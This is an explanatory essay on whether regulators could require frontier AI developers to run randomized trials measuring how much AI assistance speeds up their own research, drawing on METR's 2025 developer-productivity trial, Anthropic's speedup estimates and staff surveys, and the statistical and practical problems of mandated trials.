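# Could regulators require AI developers to run randomized trials of AI assistance on their own research?

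## What a required productivity trial would measure

In a randomized trial, such as a drug test, chance decides who gets a treatment and who doesn't. Researchers have more recently used this method to measure how AI affects people's work, by allowing AI on some of the work, forbidding it on the rest, and comparing the results. A regulator could in principle require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to run such trials on their own research staff at regular intervals and report the results. As far as the public record shows, no law or bill does this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing it, listing such trials among fourteen ways to track AI's part in AI research. The paper recommends that companies and outside researchers start tracking and that governments support them, but it doesn't call for governments to require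 it.

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the research and development that produces AI systems. Chan and colleagues divide that work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A researcher who asks a chatbot for hypotheses has automated a small part of this work, and a team of AI agents might one day do all of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines the term slightly differently, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. The difference matters for a trial because the second definition makes it true by definition that automation accelerates research. Under the first, a company could hand much of its research to AI and gain little speed, so any speedup would have to be measured.

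Governments have a reason to want this measurement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 explains that AI could progress faster than people can measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Chan and colleagues add that policymakers may have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in the research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Knowing whether AI makes the research 10% faster or four times faster helps with each of these decisions.

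### One company, several numbers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about this than most companies, and its figures vary widely depending on what is measured. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The paper also reported a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks both figures are too high. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version, where its best guess was a little under two but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

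The factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it in a threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that it already has.

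Most of that evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate that Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) rightly calls tentative. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

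The staff polls do not settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. People are not good at judging how long a job would have taken them under conditions they did not face, whereas a trial has them work both with and without AI.

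### The smallest trial

The template is a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes it in full. AI made the programmers slower, though they thought it had made them faster. A version with just one researcher at an AI company would work as follows.

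1. The researcher lists, say, twenty real tasks from the coming weeks: fix this data loader, rerun that experiment with a smaller model.
2. For each task, she estimates how long it would take her with AI and how long without.
3. A coin toss decides, task by task, whether she may use AI.
4. She does the work and records the hours, including any corrections that a reviewer asks for.
5. Somebody divides the average time of the AI-allowed tasks by the average time of the others.

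Becker and colleagues report the result as a percentage change:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If tasks average 3 hours with AI allowed and 4.5 hours without it, S is −33%, which means the researcher works 1.5 times as fast when AI is allowed.

She has to write the list before the toss, because AI can change what counts as a task. People using AI may write longer code for the same result, or break one job into three, which would raise a count of lines or finished jobs even though nobody had got more done. The time estimates also have to come before the toss, so that it cannot influence them. Becker and colleagues used these estimates as a measure of difficulty in a regression, to remove some of the noise that arises when easy and hard tasks are split unevenly. One of their tasks concerned a text-splitting function that treated every exclamation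 mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. The method relies on averages because a single task reveals almost nothing about AI's effect.

In the 2025 trial, programmers on an "AI-allowed" task could work without AI if they expected no help from it. The ratio therefore measures the effect of having access to AI. That is probably what a regulator would want to know, since people outside trials can also choose not to use their tools.

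The groups in a trial are its *arms*, and the *control* arm works without the AI under test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper about a test of AI's ability to reproduce published research, describes both arms of its trial. Participants in one arm worked with a coding agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those in the control arm could use documentation, forums and ordinary web search, and had to add a code to every Google query to suppress the AI summaries.

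The control arm in a productivity trial always has some tools, so any measured gain is relative to those tools. One of the sixteen trial specialists interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made this point, noting that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants. At an AI company, the control arm might use last year's model. That would be a legitimate trial, but it would measure how much the new model adds to the old one rather than the full effect of AI assistance.

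*Uplift* is how much AI access improves human performance compared with not having it. A 2x speed uplift means that the same task takes half the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for this kind of experiment, lists several conflicting uses of the word: the UK institute ties uplift to what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. Uplift can also be negative, although the word sounds positive.

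The *unit of randomization* is whatever is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. In the trial above it is the task, so each researcher works under both conditions and her skill affects both averages. A company could instead assign each person or team to one condition for months. That would resemble normal work more closely, but assigning sixteen people individually would yield only sixteen random assignments, while METR's trial got 246 from sixteen programmers by randomizing tasks.

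### What the coin does, and what it leaves undone

Using a company's existing logs to compare heavy AI users with light ones would be far cheaper than a trial, but it would mislead. Heavy users may be keener programmers, have work that happens to suit AI, or sit on the teams that got the most new computing power that quarter. Any of these would make them look faster even if AI did nothing for them. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in one group differ systematically from the rest. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that in organisations generally, AI use and performance can rise together without one having caused the other.

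The same problem arises within one person's work. A researcher who chooses when to use AI will use it on tasks that AI does well, and those may be tasks that were quick anyway. Comparing this year with last year is no better, because the staff, the computing budget and the codebase have all changed. If a coin toss decides whether she can use AI on each task, then over enough tasks the hard ones, the dull ones and the ones that suit AI will be spread across both arms, and any remaining difference will be due to either AI or chance.

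A *confidence interval* shows how much luck could have affected a trial's result. It gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. With twenty tasks, one bug that takes three days to fix could shift the average substantially, and the interval would be very wide. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates the problem, though it was not a randomized trial. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a rule set its threshold at 2, that estimate would be compatible with both compliance and breach. The interval also accounts for luck under only one method of analysis. Lorica notes that the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 as METR varied its analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included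 models from other companies.

*Contamination* occurs after randomization, when the treatment leaks into the control arm or one arm's work affects the other's. A researcher on a no-AI task may quietly ask a chatbot, or build on code that a colleague's AI wrote. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Researchers at an AI company have easy access to AI. If AI does help, such contamination makes the arms' results more alike and the measured uplift too small.

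The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is being studied. If everyone works a little faster because their hours are being recorded, the average time falls in both arms and the ratio between them may stay the same, but it will change if only one arm speeds up. Participants always know which arm they are in because, as Paskov and colleagues observe, nobody can use an AI system without noticing it, so researchers cannot disguise the treatment with a placebo.

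### Faster tasks and a faster company

If a trial found that staff finish their tasks four times as fast with AI, the company would not necessarily make progress four times as fast. Suppose half of a project's calendar time goes to tasks like those in the trial, and the other half to waiting for training runs to finish. A fourfold speedup on the tasks would cut the project to 62.5% of its original time, making it 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the tasks instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

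Computing power is the obvious limit on how much AI assistance can speed up overall progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI assistance speeds up research work without directly supplying more chips or data, and that the easiest ideas go first, so AI must make research work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic names two other limits. Review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and people are still better at choosing which problems deserve attention.

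*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a claim like "4x" more strictly. Under its definition, the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff that worked four times as many hours, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. In spring 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models raised productivity that much.

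A trial can also understate the gains from AI if it times only tasks listed in advance. Anthropic describes more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have put that work on a list. Such gains belong to *value uplift*, the rise in the worth of everything a person gets done.

In its assessment, METR started with the company's overall progress, which is what a regulator cares about, and then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. A randomized trial of task speed gives strong evidence about cause, but only for the tasks it tests. To estimate AI's effect on overall progress from such a trial, a regulator would still need to know how much of the research consists of similar tasks and what limits the pace of the rest.

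### What "feasible" means

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of trials that compare people, AI, and people with AI as "moderate", mainly because skilled participants are expensive and the trials take a lot of work to set up. They had willing companies in mind, but a requirement also has to work on unwilling ones. Whether it is feasible depends on the answers to six questions.

1. **Can a company still form a control group?** By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and one employee had not written any for about five months.
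2. **Can anyone choose the tasks fairly?** They need to resemble the company's real research, and the company knows in advance which ones flatter the result it would prefer.
3. **Can the company keep the arms apart?** Its researchers share code, advice and tools all day.
4. **Can a trial finish in time?** If the model changes halfway through, the result describes no particular model, and a slow trial describes one that the staff have stopped using.
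5. **Is it affordable?** The cost includes the hours of scarce researchers, who may work more slowly for the sake of the measurement, and it grows with the precision that the regulator wants.
6. **May a regulator order it?** Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on signs of AI R&D automation, and ordering an experiment goes further than asking for information.

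## The 2025 METR trial: slower work that felt faster

Before METR's trial, most experiments on AI coding tools had found that programmers worked faster with them. Becker and colleagues thought those results were hard to apply to normal work. Some researchers had given everyone the same invented exercise. In one experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, built a basic web server 56% faster than programmers without it. But most software work is unlike building a basic web server, and the model had probably seen many examples of that task in training. Other researchers had followed real work but counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which AI can inflate, so METR measured how long real tasks took.

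### Sixteen maintainers and their to-do lists

The participants maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. METR found them through professional contacts, online forums and GitHub, a site that hosts such projects. Of the fifty-one people who filled in a form, sixteen were included in the results. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and a compiler for the Haskell programming language.

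The participants listed bug fixes, new features and other jobs, and METR asked them to split long ones into tasks of two hours or less where possible. Coin flips assigned 136 of the 246 tasks to the AI-allowed arm and 110 to the other. Participants promised to finish all of them, in any order.

On tasks that allowed AI, participants mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They usually used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. METR provided the subscription and trained each participant until they could get the agent to change a file in their own project and then undo the change. On the other tasks, participants could not use generative AI, including autocomplete that ran on a language model, but could use ordinary search engines.

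METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have rewarded speed, but Becker and colleagues worried that it would also tempt people to split their tasks into smaller ones or hand in worse work.

### From hours to a percentage

The participants timed themselves, counting only active work and not time spent waiting for a reviewer. Because most participants also recorded their screens, METR could check these reports. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by self-reported times and 25% by recording length. Participants could evidently report how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition.

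The plain ratio of the two averages gives a slowdown of 34%. That is too high, because the coin happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed arm. Before the toss, participants had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 for tasks randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 for the rest. F is the participant's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else that made the task quick or slow. β measures AI's effect among tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time, S, is e^β − 1. The trial's estimate of S was 19%, which gives a β of about 0.17.

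Using logarithms treats the effect of AI as proportional to the task's length, so AI adds about 11 minutes to a one-hour task and 46 minutes to a four-hour one. Because the forecasts came before random assignment, even bad ones cannot bias the comparison towards either arm.

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with almost no slowdown or a very large one. The authors also checked whether the result depended on their own choices. For example, about 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so the authors filled in the average time that reviewers' corrections took. When they instead assumed a full hour for the missing cases in one arm and zero in the other, the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

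### What everyone expected

METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, to predict the result. It told them about the trial's design, the projects and the participants' experience with AI, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table compares their predictions and the participants' own estimates with the measured result, using the example of a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

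| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Participants, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Participants, after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The participants' second estimate is the most striking, because by then they had worked under both conditions, often for weeks. But METR collected the two estimates differently. Participants made forecasts for one task at a time, while in the exit survey they gave a single number for the whole trial, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. The change from 24% to 20% is therefore weak evidence about whether they learned anything. The survey question resembles the one Anthropic asked its research staff,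 whose median answer was four.

METR may also have nudged the participants slightly toward expecting AI to speed them up. Its welcome document called the study a "Human Uplift Pilot" and suggested that they might like to know whether AI sped them up. But this cannot explain much of the gap, since the outside experts were even more optimistic.

Participants were better at comparing tasks with each other. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew as the savings they expected shrank. But they thought AI saved time on tasks where it slowed them down.

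### Where the time went

To see how participants spent their time, METR paid labellers to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and mark each activity to within about ten seconds. After discarding flawed recordings, it had 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI allowed, participants spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent more than the time this saved on writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

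The recordings are better evidence of what kind of work AI added than of how much. In *Not So Fast*, Steve Newman (2025), who had early access to the study and its authors, reports that this breakdown leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos were cheaper to label.

One participant, the maintainer of a browser engine written in JavaScript, later described how work with AI could feel faster than it was. He had an agent write large numbers of tests, but it kept ignoring the project's style despite plenty of examples in neighbouring files, so he checked its work and rewrote his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go badly wrong, and he would have to restart it. He had forecast an hour for a job that took more than four. Yet he enjoyed making a game of the dull chore by trying to get the agent to do everything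 with as little help as possible. On tasks without AI he just sat down and coded. Being recorded kept him from getting distracted in both conditions, a Hawthorne effect that would largely cancel out in the ratio of completion times with and without AI.

Some participants told METR that work with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor. They may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and people who find a job less tiring can easily conclude that it went faster. The trial did not test that explanation directly.

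### Why AI cost time

Participants were free to ignore the AI, so in theory it should never have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons why it did. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. They mostly divided the tasks into groups and compared the slowdown in each, but they also used interviews and the recordings. With only 246 tasks, the groups are small, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

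Over-optimism is one of the five factors. Someone who believes that AI saves time will keep using it after it has stopped doing so. The participants' expertise is another. METR had them rate how familiar each kind of task was, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew well. Someone who has maintained a piece of code for years may write the fix in the time it takes to explain the problem to an agent. The agent was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, writing scripts for Git (a program that tracks changes to code) for the first time, thought that AI had saved him three hours, though the trial found this kind of judgement to be unreliable.

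The projects were also hard for the AI. In such large codebases it made odd changes in unrelated places, and developers lost time finding and removing them. It also had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down, such as that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. Becker and colleagues count the size of the projects and this missing knowledge as separate causes of the slowdown, but both come from working on old, complicated software.

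The last of the five is reliability. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters read every line of AI code they used, and more than half usually had to make major changes to it. All this checking took time, which was wasted when they gave up on a suggestion. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything out and writing the code himself.

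METR also checked whether the experiment itself had caused the slowdown. A few participants broke the rules, but labellers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that forbade it. METR had already excluded one developer for widespread cheating. Some participants used an unfamiliar editor for the AI tasks, but those who used similar editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24%. Participants left 13 tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, and the developers who finished every task still slowed down by 21%.

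Overuse of AI is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the slowdown. According to Newman, people who said they had used AI as they normally would did only 70 of the tasks. The other 176 were done by people who had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. This Hawthorne effect occurs only in the AI arm, so it does not cancel out when the two arms are compared. The people who reported normal use slowed down less, though AI didn't speed them up either.

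AI might also have led developers to do more on each task, in which case the extra time would have produced more output. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If larger tasks explained the slowdown, the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks should have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

### The objections

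Critics immediately pointed out that sixteen people is a small number. But the trial randomized 246 tasks, and the size of the interval depends mainly on the number of tasks and how much their times vary. Becker and colleagues also recalculated the interval in ways that allow for similarities among one developer's tasks. Most of these gave similar answers, but one, which treated the developers themselves as a random sample, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval's lower end was 2%, so it would not have to widen much to reach zero. Adding more tasks also would not make these sixteen people representative of programmers in general.

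The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) makes a more technical criticism in *Are developers finally out of a job*. He denies that the trial had a control group, since the same sixteen people worked both with and without AI. This seems too strong, because the trial compares tasks, and the tasks without AI are the control group. His better objection is that participants chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI. If someone did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, and left the AI tasks for the evening, the AI tasks could take longer even if the AI was helping. Becker and colleagues heard of nobody who worked this way but concede they cannot rule it out. A later trial could randomize the order too, but that would make participants' work less like their normal work.

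Recht also objects that the regression assumes AI affects everyone equally. The effect clearly varied, since about a quarter of the participants worked faster with AI. But the coin toss still makes β a fair estimate of the average effect on the logarithmic scale, as long as one task's assignment doesn't affect another task's time. Recht's doubts about a precise figure are reasonable, and METR has published the data, as he asked, so that others can run their own checks. He does accept that people were much too optimistic about AI.

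METR is more confident that developers overestimated the speedup than that AI slowed them down. METR (2025) describes considering a title for its main chart that mentioned the overestimate but not the slowdown. The evidence for the overestimate was stronger, and METR expected it to hold in more settings. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero but far from the 20% saving that participants believed in. Even if AI had made no difference, they would have been wrong by 20 percentage points.

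The most popular objection was that the participants did not know how to use the tools. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suggested the trial had mostly measured people who were still learning a difficult tool. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among programmers with no more practice, and that over 90% of the participants already had experience prompting language models. The outside experts knew about the participants' experience when they made their predictions. A statistical adviser to METR, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, added that 14 of the 16 rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end.

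If the learning curve were steep, participants should also have improved with practice, but they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Willison pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours, who did work faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and belonged in that group. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the group's speedup from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question. Rush allows that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, and the trial did not measure those.

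He also raised a problem that more practice would not fix. Programmers who use AI all day may get worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speedup partly because the no-AI tasks took longer than before. A regulator could therefore see the measured uplift rise from one year to the next even if the AI had not improved.

Mowshowitz was partly persuaded by the argument about experience, but he also stressed that the setting was unfavourable to AI. AI helps most when people lack skill or are doing something unfamiliar, and METR had recruited experts to work on code they knew very well. METR agreed, writing that its results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This limits where the figure applies, but doesn't make it wrong for the people in the trial.

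A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suspected that the hourly pay contributed to the slowdown, because it gave participants little reason to hurry and might have tempted them to relax while the AI ran. METR paid the same rate in both arms, so general slowness would cancel out. But working with an agent involves pauses that ordinary programming does not, and the recordings showed more idle time with AI, so the pay may have added slightly to the slowdown.

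### What carries over to a mandate

METR measured the 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025, mostly in February and March, so it doesn't show the effect of AI today. By February 2026, METR thought AI's effect on developers' speed had probably improved since the trial, but it couldn't say by how much because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI for a follow-up. Even in 2025, the figure would have been a poor guide to AI's effect at an AI company. As Newman points out, some of the work there, such as coding a small training experiment, suits AI much better than fixing a bug in a million-line project, and the staff may be better at using their own tools.

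The trial's method applies to other settings better than its measured slowdown does. METR showed that researchers can randomize real work, on tasks people already wanted to do, using task lists, a coin toss, time sheets and screen recordings. The recordings made the trial much more credible because they let METR check the hours and catch rule-breaking. Without them, a regulator would have to take a company's word for both. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot but the method promising for early warning of AI R&D automation.

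The trial also showed that sincere people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work, which matters because staff surveys are much easier to run than trials. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found a similar pattern beyond METR's sixteen developers. The benefits looked stronger when studies relied on people's perceptions than when they used objective measures.

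A regulator could not reliably correct surveys by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism, because the error can differ between studies. Participants in METR's trial estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points to the earlier Copilot experiment, where people guessed that they had gained about 35% and the measured gain was 56%. The interval around that measurement ran from 21% to 89%, so their guess may have been about right. Subtracting 39 points from it would have made a substantial gain look like a small loss.

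## The case for requiring trials

No single author seems to have made the whole case for requiring these trials. Parts of it come from people who want different things.

OpenAI comes closest to asking for a legal duty. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it and its competitors "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that builds better AI. It also wants shared measurement standards, but doesn't mention randomized trials. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to consider making companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The indicators it suggests include the share of research contributions that AI produces, but not trials.

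*Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes trials among its measures, but not among the four it suggests for confidential reporting to governments. One of those four is how a company divides its computing power among activities. Redwood Research would like a third party to run a standard survey of staff at every AI company. Requiring trials would combine the legal duty that OpenAI wants with the method that METR used in 2025.

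### Sixteen opinions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, so it took the model's inability to replace even an entry-level AI researcher as a sign that other fields were safe too. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that they no longer helped to settle the matter, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

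According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question in that survey was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

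Five of the sixteen participants first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic sent messages to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly gave the new answer. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review to match.

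The survey's wording was also slanted. Anthropic told staff at the top of the survey that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems. It had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only Anthropic's summaries of them. It was more concerned that the answers were coarse and that people in its own trials had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

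METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Based on the evidence in the risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was probably right, but nobody could have known that from the survey. If a company used a model only internally, there would be no evidence from public use.

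Anthropic asked its staff to forecast whether AI could replace a researcher. A trial would not have answered that question, because it measures how much faster researchers work when they have AI. METR recommended tracking things like algorithmic efficiency and improving the survey, for example by adding an option for a chance below 1%. It mentioned uplift trials only as one way to compare AI's progress in different sciences.

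METR's other objection does support trials. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research enormously while people still direct it. Staff opinion is a poor guide to that kind of speedup. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue on Opus 4.6, quotes Anthropic's estimates of how much the model raised productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

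Counting output doesn't settle the question either. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code how much more its researchers get done. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

If a researcher spent half her time coding before AI, and AI multiplies her code output by 8, her total output rises by a factor of 2.83. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of her work and that a line of code is worth as much as it was before.

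The second assumption is doubtful, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa draws on METR's 2025 trial, in which developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a 95% interval). Dividing the eightfold rise by those two numbers gives a U of about 2.6 or 1.8. Whether AI has doubled these researchers' output therefore depends partly on a figure from a randomized trial of models now long out of date. A new trial could update that figure. Kwa's best guess for U is about 2.5, though he thinks it would need to be about 3.5 to double the overall pace of AI research, which also depends on computing power.

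### What companies choose to publish

Opus 4.6 was a public model, but companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the evidence on AI R&D automation exists only inside the companies. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call the information that companies release "patchy". They write that companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it, that some of it is commercially sensitive, and that companies may prefer to share whatever supports a story that attracts investors.

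AI companies have reasons not to run productivity trials voluntarily. The trials take up the time of highly paid staff and expose how a company works. A company might also dislike the result whichever way it came out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that if people working with AI did much better than AI alone, that could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about unemployment or a loss of control.

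A company that is free to choose can also run several trials and publish the most favorable one. Even if AI made no difference, a company that ran ten trials and used the usual 95% standard would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one that showed a statistically significant speedup. It could also time its trials to suit itself, running one just after a strong new model arrived or delaying one until a government had made its decision.

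Requiring companies to publish every trial would not be enough to stop this, because a company could avoid embarrassing results by running no trials. Anyone who wants to rely on trial results therefore has a reason to require trials as well as publication.

Outside review still depends largely on developers' goodwill. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR says it wants to move away from such arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had the authority to ask for an external review when Anthropic issued its next risk report in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not done so and thinks it should next time.

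Toner and colleagues are wary of compulsion, however. Some workshop participants who had worked in government praised AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Strict legal requirements might give company lawyers more say over what to share, and might oblige companies to keep reporting indicators that are no longer useful. The workshop's list of indicators includes researchers' impressions but no randomized trials. The concern about lawyers is weaker for trials than for other information, since a company that runs no trials has no results to withhold. But a trial requirement could make companies more guarded about everything else they now tell officials.

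### Ordering people to take part

When METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial, many developers refused to work without AI. Such refusals distort the result as well as shrinking the sample. Suppose a set of tasks takes every researcher at a company six hours without AI. With AI, half of them need two hours and the other half need four. The average with AI is three hours, so AI makes the company's researchers twice as fast. If the first half refuse to work without AI, the trial includes only the second half, and the measured speedup is 1.5.

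An employer can assign work, so a trial inside a company need not depend on volunteers. None of the proposals for tracking AI R&D automation seems to use this argument, though it may be the best reason to involve a regulator. The argument holds only if the company can't choose who takes part. Managers will want to excuse busy people, who may be the ones who rely on AI most. Somebody would have to draw names at random from the full staff list and allow very few exceptions.

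Assigning researchers to a trial gets them to take part, but it can't make them try equally hard in both arms or record their hours honestly. They can distort the result by working more slowly in one arm, without their time sheets looking odd. For example, a researcher might need four hours for a typical task without AI and two hours with it, a true speedup of 2. If she resents the no-AI tasks and lets them stretch to five hours, the trial will show a speedup of 2.5. If she has heard that a result of 2 would bring new restrictions on her project, she might let the AI tasks stretch to two and a half hours, and the trial will show 1.6.

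The volunteers in 2025 had little to gain or lose from the result, but an AI developer's employees have managers who care about it, and some may own shares in the company. The follow-ups to Anthropic's survey show how easily an employer can become involved in its staff's answers, even without meaning harm.

Screen recordings would help, as they did in 2025, but they show whether someone was working more reliably than how hard they worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring whether participants follow the rules on AI use, because even a properly randomized trial can fail if people in one arm follow them less closely than people in the other. Compulsion would thus replace error from people refusing to take part with error from people taking part half-heartedly. That is probably still an improvement if someone outside the company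 runs the trial, because an outsider can examine a reluctant participant's recordings and finished work but has no data on someone who refused.

### The same trial, over and over

The figures companies now publish are hard to compare. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents in its research organization for every human workday. Nobody can tell from these two numbers whether AI has sped up research more at Anthropic or at OpenAI. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

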